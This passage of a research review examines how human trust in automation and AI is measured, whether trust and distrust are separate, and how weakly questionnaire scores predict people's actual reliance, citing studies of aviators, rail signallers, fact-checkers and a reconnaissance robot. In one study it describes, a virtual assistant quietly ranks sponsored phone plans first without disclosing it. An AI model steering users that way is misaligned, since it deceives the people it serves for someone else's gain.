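State trust, meaning trust in one system at one time, needs different questions. The best-known scale, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 items. McGrath, Lack and colleagues cut it to three in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), because 12 are too many to answer repeatedly during a task. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Malle and Ullman, has 16 items about a robot's performance and its moral qualities. People can skip any that don't apply, which is useful if they think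 it makes no sense to call a machine sincere, but two people's scores may then come from different questions.

Many researchers write their own questions instead. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues found in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) that these custom measures were more common than any published scale and were often a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Lee and Moray also asked how confident people were in doing the task themselves, on the theory that people rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

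| Instrument | Subject | Items | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to Trust Inventory | People in general | 12 | Most people keep their promises |
| Merritt's propensity scale | Machines in general | 6 | I tend to trust machines |
| Jian's scale | One system | 12 | The system is dependable |
| Short version of Jian's scale | One system | 3 | I can trust the system |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | One robot or system | 16 | The word "sincere" describes it |
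| Single rating | One system | 1 | How much do you trust it? |

A general tendency to trust is only sometimes related to trust in a particular system. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Their trust in other people was not clearly related to their trust in any of the three systems. Their general trust in machines was related to their trust in the system, but only when the system had performed well (correlations of 0.41 to 0.67). When it had performed badly, the correlations were close to zero, so a bad record seems to outweigh a general tendency to trust machines.

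*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also found only a weak relationship between general trust in AI and trust in specific financial advice, with a standardised coefficient of 0.20. The coefficient fell to 0.05 when the analysis included people's opinions of the advice itself.

### How answers become a score

People answer Jian's 12 items on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items express distrust, so researchers who want a single trust score reverse them by subtracting each answer from 8. Someone who has worked with the faulty-camera robot might answer like this:

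| Statement, paraphrased | Answer | Value in the trust score |
|---|---|---|
| It deceives people | 1 | 7 |
| It behaves in an underhand way | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of it | 5 | 3 |
| I am wary of it | 6 | 2 |
| Its actions will cause harm | 5 | 3 |
| I have confidence in it | 4 | 4 |
| It provides security | 3 | 3 |
| It has integrity | 6 | 6 |
| It is dependable | 3 | 3 |
| It is reliable | 3 | 3 |
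| I can trust it | 3 | 3 |
| I am familiar with it | 5 | 5 |

The average of the last column is 4.1, just above the midpoint of 4. The three-item version uses only the answers on confidence, reliability and trust, which average 3.3. The full scale gives a higher score mainly because this person considers the robot honest, but an honest robot can still fail to detect gunmen.

The same thing seems to have happened in one of McGrath and colleagues' later studies. People who read about a virtual assistant that had recommended a bad phone plan gave it an average of 3.45 on the full scale, while others who read the same description gave it an average of 2.66 on the short one. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't interchangeable. The familiarity item also fits the scale poorly, since people can know a system well because it has failed them often. Its correlation with the rest of the scale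 was only 0.33 to 0.39.

### Consistency and the number of factors

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, define measurement reliability as consistency, for example between two occasions or between items that are meant to measure the same thing. Researchers usually report agreement between items as Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, then, in its standardised form:

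alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha rises when the items agree more closely or when there are more of them. Razin and Feigh recommend at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. They recommend staying below 0.95 because a higher value suggests that the items repeat one another. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, Jian's scale had an alpha of 0.94 or 0.95, and the three-item short version had 0.97. By the formula for alpha, the three items correlate at about 0.92 on average, so people are answering almost the same question three times. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), sets of three trust items had alphas of about 0.95 to 0.96, which suggests similar repetition.

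A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose six items on trust correlate at 0.7 with one another, as do six reversed items on distrust, but items from the two sets correlate at only 0.4. The average correlation is then 0.54 and alpha is 0.93, even though the items form two distinct groups. Researchers find such groups with factor analysis, which identifies sets of items, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together.

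The original evidence for the factor structure of Jian's scale was weak. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database on a George Mason University website, found that the scale's development met 6 of 13 guidelines. Jian and colleagues tested single words and then turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. They reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. A newer 19-item scale by Körber has evidence of both, but its review in the same database, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), found no test of its factor structure. Two of its items were added after the analysis.

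### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues disagree, based on a study in which 1,485 people each watched two videos, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems behaved badly. A model that treated trust and distrust as a single factor fitted the answers poorly. Separating them improved the fit, though it still wasn't good on every test. RMSEA, a measure of misfit, fell from 0.157 to 0.103, which was still above the researchers' target of 0.06.

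They also found that positive feelings had a moderate correlation with trust but only a weak negative one with distrust. They recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust, without reversing any items. The person in the example would then score 3.9 for trust and 3.6 for distrust.

Separate trust and distrust scores can distinguish people whose combined scores are similar. Someone who knows nothing about a system might answer 1 to every item, which gives a combined score of 3.5. Someone with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust it might answer 7 to every item, which gives 4.5. Both scores are near the midpoint, although only the second person has strong opinions about the system. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes good poems but supplies false scientific references, which gives a user grounds for both trust and distrust. However, this example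 doesn't require distrust to be a separate attitude, because asking how far the user trusts the chatbot with each task would capture the same opinion.

The two factors could also be a product of the wording. *Who's a yea‐sayer?* (2022) discusses acquiescence, the tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. A person with this tendency gives higher ratings both to "I am wary of the system" and to "I can trust the system". This weakens the negative correlation between the two items and makes them appear to measure separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that mixing positive and negative items has produced misleading factors in scales for usability and website design, but they argue that the case of trust and distrust is different because there are independent theoretical reasons to separate them.

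McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they could not rule out an effect of wording and continued to use a single score. Researchers could test for this effect by writing positive and negative versions of both the trust and the distrust items, then checking whether the answers group by meaning or by wording. Scharowski's team suggest that future work examine whether distrust predicts reliance in cases where trust does not.

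The wording and order of items may also raise or lower scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that Jian's scale is skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. In the standard order, all five distrust items come first, which might influence later answers.

Acquiescence can explain only part of the skew, because the reversed items mostly cancel it out. Even someone who gives every item a 7 scores only 4.5, half a point above the midpoint. Another possible cause is that few people accuse a machine of deceit. A person who answers 1 to the two items about deception and underhand behaviour, and 4 to everything else, also scores 4.5. So an average slightly above 4 is not good evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two groups on the same scale is safer, because the skew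 should affect both.

Removing the negative items solves one problem, but it leaves the three-item version with no reversed items, so someone who agrees with everything gets the maximum score of 7.

### Responding to a change in the system

Trust scales should also be sensitive, meaning that scores change when a system becomes better or worse. Jian's scale does well on this test. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, people gave a virtual assistant that had recommended a good phone plan an average of 5.0, compared with 3.4 for one that had recommended a bad plan. The short version is at least as sensitive. An assistant that put sponsored plans first without saying so averaged 2.9 on the short version, compared with 5.3 for an honest assistant, even though none of the items mention dishonesty.

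A single question may be enough to detect changes in trust. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared a single-question measure with two validated questionnaires, including the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, in a simulated COVID-19 triage. All three were about equally sensitive to changes in trust.

The failures in these tests were easy to notice, though. In Scharowski's videos, the untrustworthy chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the untrustworthy vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A questionnaire that detects such failures may not detect a small drop in a sensor's accuracy, especially if respondents haven't noticed it.

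### Predicting what people do

A trust scale has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outcome that matters, which in dangerous work is whether people rely on the system. A scale can be consistent, have a clear factor structure and respond to changes in the system, but still lack criterion validity. A scale is sensitive if its average scores differ between a good system and a bad one, but criterion validity also requires the scores to show which of two people using the same system is more likely to follow it.

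Self-rated skill with AI is a real example of this kind of failure. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that AI literacy scales, most of which rely on self-ratings, generally have good evidence of internal consistency and factor structure. But it also pooled three studies that compared self-ratings with objective tests, and found a correlation of only 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold for other scales. Trust ratings may do better, since people presumably know their own attitudes better than their own skill, but this needs to be tested against their behaviour.

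Few validation studies have made that test. Participants in McGrath and colleagues' studies didn't use a system. They read a short description of one, rated their trust in it, and said whether they would follow its recommendation. Statistical models that included trust scores explained 70% to 88% of the variation in people's intention to use the system. But someone who has just rated a system as trustworthy would rarely have reason to say they would ignore it. The researchers had also chosen the three short items partly for their correlation with stated intention. They acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour.

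| Study | Contact with the system | Outcome compared with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' original paper | None reported | None reported |
| McGrath and colleagues | Read a description | Stated intention to follow it |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Watched videos | None; compared scores for good and bad AI |
| *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* | Rated a technician who had an AI assistant | Stated likelihood of using them again |
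| *Trustworthy FinAInce* | Judged financial advice | Stated intention to rely on it |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Used an AI fact-checker | Actual use of its advice |

Scharowski and colleagues describe the difference in trust scores between their good and bad systems as evidence of criterion validity, but in this report's terms it shows sensitivity.

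Trust scores in the fact-checking study explained 18% of the variation in use, but the study was not designed to validate a scale. Four of its ten trust items, adapted from McKnight's work on online shopping, ask how willing people are to depend on the system's information or act on it. The score therefore mixes trust with intended reliance, which should make it predict reliance better than trust alone would. The gap between 18% and McGrath's 70% or more may also reflect differences between the tasks and scales, so it doesn't show how much prediction weakens when researchers measure behaviour instead of intentions.

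A scale that predicted reliance perfectly would still not identify overreliance. As Verí points out, a trust score is not a measure of competence.

### Ratings influenced by a person's own results

Jian's scale takes long enough to answer that researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end of the task, according to Kohn and colleagues. By then, people know how well they have done, which can affect their opinion of the system.

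Gurney and colleagues found signs of this in two sets of data from the reconnaissance missions. Participants rated the robot on 21 items, most adapted from Mayer and Davis's scale of trust in managers. Thirteen items were about ability, such as whether the camera gave accurate readings. Five were about benevolence, such as whether the robot cared about the person's welfare, and three were about integrity, such as whether the person liked the robot's values. The robot's readings and recommendations followed a script, so people who worked with the same version got different results only because they made different choices.

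In both datasets, people who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, after controlling for which version of it they had worked with and how often they had followed it. Each additional correct decision was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale in the first dataset, which covered 24 decisions, and 0.10 points higher in the second, which covered 45. At the second rate, ten more correct decisions would be associated with a rating about one point higher.

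The results for the other qualities were less consistent. More successful people rated the robot as more capable only in the second dataset, but adding their choices to the model did not significantly improve it (P = 0.079). In the first dataset, only 78 people had answered all the ability items, too few for a fair test. More successful people rated the robot higher on integrity, roughly its honesty and principles, only in the first dataset.

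Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who did well felt good and gave the robot some of the credit, or that people who did badly preferred to blame it. But part of the effect may be reasonable. If two people received the same advice and followed it equally often, the one with worse results must have followed more of the wrong advice. That person suffered more from the robot's mistakes and may have noticed more of them. This could justify a lower rating for the robot's ability, but hardly for its kindness, since it treated both people equally kindly.

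The data also can't show that results caused the ratings. More attentive people might have made better decisions and also formed a better opinion of the robot. In the first dataset, each score was the average of three ratings, one given after each mission, so some ratings came before some of the choices. Gurney and colleagues propose an experiment that would hold people's performance constant and vary their mood.

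If results influence ratings, a questionnaire given after a task can make trust seem to predict reliance when it doesn't. Suppose a robot is usually right and two people trust it equally at the start. One follows it more often, perhaps to save effort, does better as a result, and then rates it higher. A researcher will find that the person who followed the robot more also reported more trust, even though following it led to the higher rating. If the robot is often wrong, the same process could hide a real effect of trust, because the people who trusted it most at the start would have the worst results and might give it low ratings at the end.

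In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after each one. The outcome of a trial still affected how they adjusted their trust, so asking more often does not remove this bias. But frequent ratings let researchers compare each rating with the next decision, which comes later and so cannot have influenced the rating.

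## Whether people who report more trust rely more

Among people who use the same system, those who report more trust tend to rely on it more, but usually only slightly. Researchers express the strength of this link as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that ranking people by trust gives the same order as ranking them by reliance, while 0 means that people with higher trust scores tend to rely on the system neither more nor less than others.

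### Twenty-five correlations from ten papers

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance, and found a low average correlation across people. A chapter of Patton's earlier dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives the details. It included any trust questionnaire, given at any point in a study, but only measures of reliance based on what people did, such as agreeing with a system's output or switching it on. The mean correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

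Patton labels each result by the kind of behaviour, and sorting the results by those labels shows some differences:

| Behaviour | Correlations | Papers | Range | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to alarms (alarm compliance) | 10 | 4 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Accepting silence (all-clear reliance) | 9 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Switching automation on | 6 | 3 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 |

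All nine correlations between reported trust and reliance on the system's all-clears are positive. People may act on an alarm they doubt because ignoring a real one would be too dangerous, whereas doing nothing when the system is silent requires some confidence in it. But six of the nine correlations come from two papers, three from each, so the pattern may not hold in other studies.

The highest and lowest correlations are the least reliable because they come from small samples. The highest, 0.71, comes from six people in a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, and its 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about −0.24 to 0.97. The lowest, −0.23, comes from 18 people. Chance alone would produce about half of the variance among the 25 correlations, so their wide range is weak evidence that the link between trust and reliance really differs that much from task to task.

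The average also counts some people more than once. Five of the correlations come from a 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues, two for 360 people and three for groups of 120. The three groups are presumably the same 360 people divided up, so each person would count three times. Patton calls the average of 0.15 weighted, but it matches the simple average of the listed results (0.145). Weighting them by sample size gives 0.165, and averaging within each paper before averaging across papers gives 0.23. The dissertation's discussion gives a different figure, 0.13, but all of these correlations are low.

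The simple average leaves out one known result. In 2019, Wiczorek and Meyer reported a correlation of 0.31 between trust and all-clear reliance, but they gave no figure for alarm compliance, where the correlation was not significant. With 80 participants, the missing value must lie between about −0.22 and 0.22, and including it would leave the average between 0.13 and 0.15. Results that Patton never saw are a bigger concern. Many papers measured both trust and reliance but did not report the statistics the review needed, and researchers may be more willing to report a correlation when it is significant. If so, the true average is lower still.

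### What a correlation of 0.15 means in practice

Suppose a manager wants to know which of two operators relies more on a system, and has only their trust scores. If trust and reliance are bivariate normal, meaning that they follow bell curves and are related in a straight line, the chance that the more trusting operator is also the more reliant is

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.15 gives 55%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The correlation of 0.425 from the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier gives 64%.

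A manager might want to use a trust questionnaire to find the quarter of operators who rely on the system most and give them extra training. If the correlation between trust and reliance were 0.15, 31% of the most trusting quarter would also be in the most reliant quarter. At a correlation of 0.425, 44% would be, compared with 25% if the manager chose operators at random. So even at the higher correlation, most of the training would go to the wrong people. A questionnaire could still help to compare large groups, where individual differences average out.

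### When the system itself improves

The link between trust and reliance looks much stronger in experiments that vary a system's reliability. Patton found that trust and reliance consistently rose together as systems improved. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. If both were scored from 0 to 100, an improvement that added ten points to trust would add about five to reliance. A developer who saw only the trust ratings would overestimate the change in reliance.

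Earlier experiments show similar gaps. People noticed that snow forecasts were wrong more often, but followed them almost as much. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with human advisers, participants' estimates of how often an adviser had been wrong reflected the adviser's record, but their reliance and their ratings of the adviser's reliability did not.

These findings are about changes in the system, so they don't show that a more trusting person relies more. Suppose one group uses a good system, gives it an average trust rating of 5 out of 7 and follows 90% of its advice. Another group uses a poor system, rates it 3 and follows 80%. Within each group, trust ratings might not predict who follows more advice. A researcher who pooled the two groups would still find a positive correlation, because the good system raised both trust and reliance.

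Averaging can also make the link look stronger than it is for individuals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switch rate, but these use the average switch rate at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the differences between people at the same level, so these figures aren't comparable with 0.15.

### Fact-checking and health advice

Two experiments from 2026 found stronger correlations than the review did. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The 208 participants each saw the same eight claims, which an AI system had judged true or false. The system stated how certain it was, and participants could open the two documents it had used. They then decided whether to use its prediction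 or do more research.

The system was wrong about half the claims. Participants used 73% of its correct predictions and 36% of its incorrect ones, and rated their trust after the last claim. Those who reported more trust tended to use more of the predictions, with a correlation of 0.425. Differences in the system's accuracy can't explain this correlation, because everyone saw the same claims and predictions.

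But the paper also reports figures that don't fit a correlation of 0.425. Participants had received one of two kinds of explanation or none, and within each of these three groups the correlation between trust and use was apparently negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall correlation could then be positive only if the groups differed a lot in both trust and use, and they did not. The three figures average −0.29, which is the correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence. The group figures most likely belong to that analysis and were mislabelled. If so, they don't cast doubt on 0.425, but only the data could confirm this.

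The correlation also doesn't show that trusting participants overrelied, because it counts correct and incorrect predictions together.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, tested a new trust questionnaire against people's behaviour. Each of 385 people in Britain read one description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment within days and self-care. They then saw advice from OpenAI's o3 model, chose again and answered the questionnaires. The analysis included only the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, and the measure of behaviour was whether they switched to it.

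| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this health advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Distrust of this health advice | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Jian's general trust scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

These are the published figures. A preprint from December 2025 gave 0.37, −0.19, 0.26 and 0.09.

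Kopka and colleagues conclude that questions about a specific use explain behaviour better than general ones. That is plausible, but the difference between the two correlations (0.35 and 0.24) could be due to chance, since a standard test for correlations from the same people gives a P value of about 0.09. The new questions also come close to asking about the behaviour itself. One asks whether the person feels comfortable following the advice, and another whether they feel positive about relying on it.

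The experiment used 27 descriptions, so participants received different advice. Where the advice was sensible, people would trust it more and switch more often, as in the example of the two pooled groups. Part of the 0.35 may therefore come from differences in the advice rather than between people.

Recording reliance as a single yes-or-no choice makes its correlation with trust look smaller. Even if a normally distributed trust score perfectly determined each person's choice, the correlation could not exceed about 0.8. One choice is also a poor guide to how much a person would rely on AI advice over many decisions.

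### Army aviators and rail signallers

The link is less clear among people who operate automation for a living. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

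Before the first trial, the aviators answered a questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation, and after every trial they rated their trust in the system on Jian's scale. Those with a higher propensity reported more trust in the system. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they turned to it themselves or whether they followed its prompts. They also used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%.

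Ranes and colleagues say that these results indicate "no relationships" between stated trust and use, but a sample of 17 aviators is too small to establish that. With that many people, a true simple correlation would have to be about 0.63 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results are good evidence against a very strong link, but the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.15, or even 0.425. The lack of a difference between 70% and 90% reliability is a little more informative, because each aviator experienced both. However, they had only five minutes at a time to notice the change, while doing four tasks at once.

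An observational study of British rail signallers found a link between reported trust and reliance in real work. Researchers watched 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of an automated system that sets routes for trains. A signaller can leave the system to run or intervene, for example by setting a route before it does. The researchers recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, then asked them to rate 19 statements, one of which was that they trusted the system.

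To allow for differences between workstations, the researchers compared each signaller with others who did the same job at the same time of day. The eight who intervened least reported about 1.4 standard deviations more trust than the five who intervened most. The eight were also more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions.

That difference probably makes the link look stronger than it is, because comparing the two extremes leaves out the people in the middle. The researchers also compared the groups on 19 statements for three kinds of activity, or 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, when about three would be expected by chance, but answers to similar statements tend to agree, so the nine results aren't independent. More intervention also doesn't necessarily mean worse reliance, since signallers may have stepped in early to prevent a delay that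 the system would have caused.

The signallers' results have an advantage over most of the others because their attitudes came from years of work with the same system and their behaviour had real consequences for trains. The aviators had never used their automation before the day of the experiment.

### Trust scores taken before or after

People gave most of these trust ratings after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect what happened during it, as in the reconnaissance missions.

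| Study | Trust score | When people gave it | Link with reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranes and colleagues | Propensity | Before the first trial | None detected |
| Ranes and colleagues | State trust | After each trial | None detected |
| Kopka and colleagues | Propensity | After the decision | 0.07 |
| Kopka and colleagues | State trust, general scale | After the decision | 0.24 |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in the specific advice | After the decision | 0.35 |
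| Warren and colleagues | Trust and intention to rely | After all eight decisions | 0.425 |
| Rail signallers | State trust | After 90 minutes of work | Less intervention with more trust |

The strongest correlations come from questions about a particular system or piece of advice, asked after people had decided whether to use it. Some people may have reported trust to make sense of having switched. In Warren's experiment, people who opened the evidence and found mistakes had reason both to stop using the predictions and to give a low rating at the end.

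This problem is probably smaller for the other scores. One decision about a patient should not change how a person feels about technology in general, so the 0.07 for propensity may be a fair estimate even though people answered after the decision. The 90 minutes were a small part of the signallers' experience with the system, but years of stepping in may have shaped their opinion of it, and their opinion may also have led them to step in.

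Patton's review doesn't separate early trust scores from late ones, so it can't show how much timing matters. A simple experiment could test this using the health-advice task. Half the participants would rate their trust after seeing the advice but before choosing again, and the other half after choosing again. If the correlation were much lower among those who rated their trust first, much of the 0.35 correlation would come from people justifying what they had done. However, asking first may lead people to choose in a way that matches their rating.

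### Trust and checking

People can follow the same advice but check it to different degrees, and trust may be more closely related to how much they check advice than to whether they follow it. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted a system more tended to look at it less. Trust would therefore explain about 10% of the variation in monitoring, compared with 2% for reliance. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

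This figure comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and the other with six. Patton left out a fourth correlation, from 45 people who could click to see more information before accepting the system's suggestion. Those who reported more trust clicked more (0.35). Patton's reason, that clicking takes more effort than glancing, is reasonable, but including the result weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

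Other studies give some support to the idea that people who report more trust rely more on automation. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated task less often when they had more trust in the automation's performance. Trust in how it worked or in its purpose showed no such link. However, the researchers had noticed the pattern in their own earlier data before the formal analysis, so this was not an independent test.

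In Warren's experiment, which had many more participants, people who reported more trust tended to say they had based fewer of their decisions on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29). Both measures were self-reported, though, and the rail signallers who monitored most did not report less trust than those who monitored least.

If trust does reduce checking, it could affect safety even when it barely changes how often people follow advice. People who check a system's advice and people who don't will make different choices only when the advice is wrong. In a reliable system that is rare, so a measure of total agreement would hardly show the difference.

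### Small samples, narrow ranges and measurement error

Several features of these studies can hide a link between trust and reliance, so low correlations don't prove that trust has little influence. The most obvious is small sample size. Researchers need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 measured in 25 people would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.51.

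A correlation between trust and reliance also shrinks when the people in a study have similar levels of trust. Suppose the correlation is 0.35 among operators in general, but a study recruits operators whose trust varies only half as much, perhaps because they all had the same training. If nothing else differs, the study should find a correlation of only about 0.18. This could have affected the aviators, who were all experienced Army flyers. Uniform behaviour is also a problem. All 26 people in the main staged-fire experiment followed the robot, so no questionnaire score could correlate with whether they followed it.

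Measurement error weakens correlations too. Each score combines what researchers want to measure with accidents of the day, such as a misread question or a lapse of attention. Measurement reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to such accidents. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two measurement reliabilities multiplied together gives an estimate of what it would be without error:

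corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(measurement reliability of trust × measurement reliability of behaviour)

If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.6, correcting for measurement error raises a correlation of 0.15 to about 0.20. The 0.6 is an assumption, but a person's behaviour can vary from day to day. One rail signaller worked at the same workstation on two days, both reportedly without problems, and intervened far more on one day than on the other.

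A reliability of 0.9 may be too high for trust. Trust scales usually reach 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, but alpha only measures consistency within a single sitting. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared people's average trust ratings during a task with their scores on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust afterwards. The correlation was 0.40 for people who worked with a robot, −0.11 for those who worked with an AI system, and −0.16 for those who worked with a human partner. The last two were not clearly different from zero. The two measures may capture different things, or people may have changed their minds, but either way one measure would be a poor substitute for the other. If the reliability of the trust measure were only 0.4, the corrected correlation would be about 0.31.

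Measurement error alone is therefore unlikely to obscure a strong link. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.15, the measures of trust and reliance would both need reliabilities of about 0.3. The corrected correlation also applies only to an error-free measure of trust, which nobody has, so a manager who uses a real questionnaire to find the operators most likely to overrely has to work with the uncorrected one.

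## First choices compared with questionnaires: the reconnaissance-robot studies

To predict how much someone will rely on a system, a researcher or the system itself could use a questionnaire or watch what the person does with the first piece of advice. Gurney and colleagues compared the two approaches in three experiments with the reconnaissance robot. All participants filled in the Disposition to Trust Inventory before they started.

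### Three versions of the task

In each experiment, the robot scouted a building, and the person then chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting it on took a little time, but going without it risked a virtual death, which wasted much more time. The experiments differed in length, penalties and the robot's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues ran the first experiment online, with three missions of eight buildings. The gear took 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off, and a death sent the team back to the start of the mission. Half the participants had a robot that was never wrong, and the others had the robot with the faulty camera, which was right about 80% of the time.

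The second experiment, in *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), tested West Point cadets. They did eight missions of 15 buildings, each with a robot that the researchers introduced as new. Every robot had the faulty camera and misjudged three buildings per mission. The gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, each death added three minutes, and the team failed if it took more than ten minutes. Wearing the gear in every building used all ten minutes. Four buildings contained threats, so never wearing it added twelve minutes.

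The third experiment was online again and had one mission of 45 buildings. The robot learned during the mission and made five mistakes, two of them deadly.

### Adding one predictor at a time

Gurney and colleagues fitted four linear regressions to each dataset to predict later compliance, the percentage of recommendations after the first building that a person followed. The simplest used only the treatment, meaning which version of the robot the person worked with. The others added the inventory score, the person's first choice (whether they followed the robot at the first building), or both.

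These models are nested, which means that the simpler ones are the fuller ones with predictors left out. Adding any predictor, even a random number, reduces the unexplained variation slightly. An F-test checks whether the reduction is larger than a useless predictor would produce:

F = (reduction in unexplained variation ÷ predictors added) ÷ (unexplained variation left ÷ degrees of freedom)

F is the reduction in unexplained variation from adding a predictor, divided by the unexplained variation that remains per degree of freedom. Unexplained variation is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual compliance, and the degrees of freedom are the number of people minus the number of quantities the model estimates. A useless predictor gives an F of about 1 on average. In the first dataset, adding the first choice reduced the unexplained variation by 0.242 and left 0.022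 per degree of freedom, so F was 11.0 (P = 0.001). Adding the inventory instead gave an F of only 0.8 (P = 0.36).

| | First dataset (198 online participants) | Second dataset (53 cadets, 49 in the models) | Third dataset (148 online participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by treatment alone | 42.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Treatment and inventory | 42.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Treatment and first choice | 45.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
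| Treatment, inventory and first choice | 45.3% | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| Later compliance per extra point on the inventory | +0.7 points (−0.9 to 2.3) | +0.4 points (−1.8 to 2.6) | −5.2 points (−8.6 to −1.8) |
| Later compliance if the person followed the first recommendation | +8.6 points (3.5 to 13.7) | +4.3 points (0.7 to 7.9) | +11.5 points (5.4 to 17.6) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The first choice improved the predictions in all three datasets. The inventory added nothing in the first two, where the narrow intervals make a substantial positive effect unlikely.

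In the third dataset, people who said they trusted others more followed the robot less. Each extra point on the inventory was associated with about two more ignored recommendations out of 45. Chance is an unlikely explanation (P = 0.003), and the type of participant doesn't explain the result either, since the first dataset also came from online workers. The inventory explained about two-thirds as much additional variation here as the first choice did, and it still improved the model that included the first choice. But nobody could have used it to predict compliance, because in theory people who trust others more should follow the robot more.

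The inventory's creators expected it to predict early behaviour, not behaviour over a long period. Gurney and colleagues therefore checked whether it predicted the first choice or the first five choices, and found no significant link in any dataset. They call this strong evidence that there is no link, but that claim is too strong for the cadet data. For each extra point on the inventory, the confidence interval for the cadets runs from a fall of 18 percentage points to a rise of 19 in the chance of following the first recommendation. The first dataset gives a narrower interval, from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 7.

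### Using more than the first choice

Observing more early behaviour should improve the prediction, and in the first dataset it did. Compliance during the first mission predicted compliance over the next two. Someone who followed all eight recommendations in the first mission would be expected to comply about 6 points more afterwards than someone who followed six.

The cadets' compliance in the first mission did not predict what they did in the other seven. Gurney and colleagues could not tell whether the small sample or the different design was responsible. The small sample is probably not the whole reason, because the confidence interval for the cadets excludes an effect as large as the one in the first dataset.

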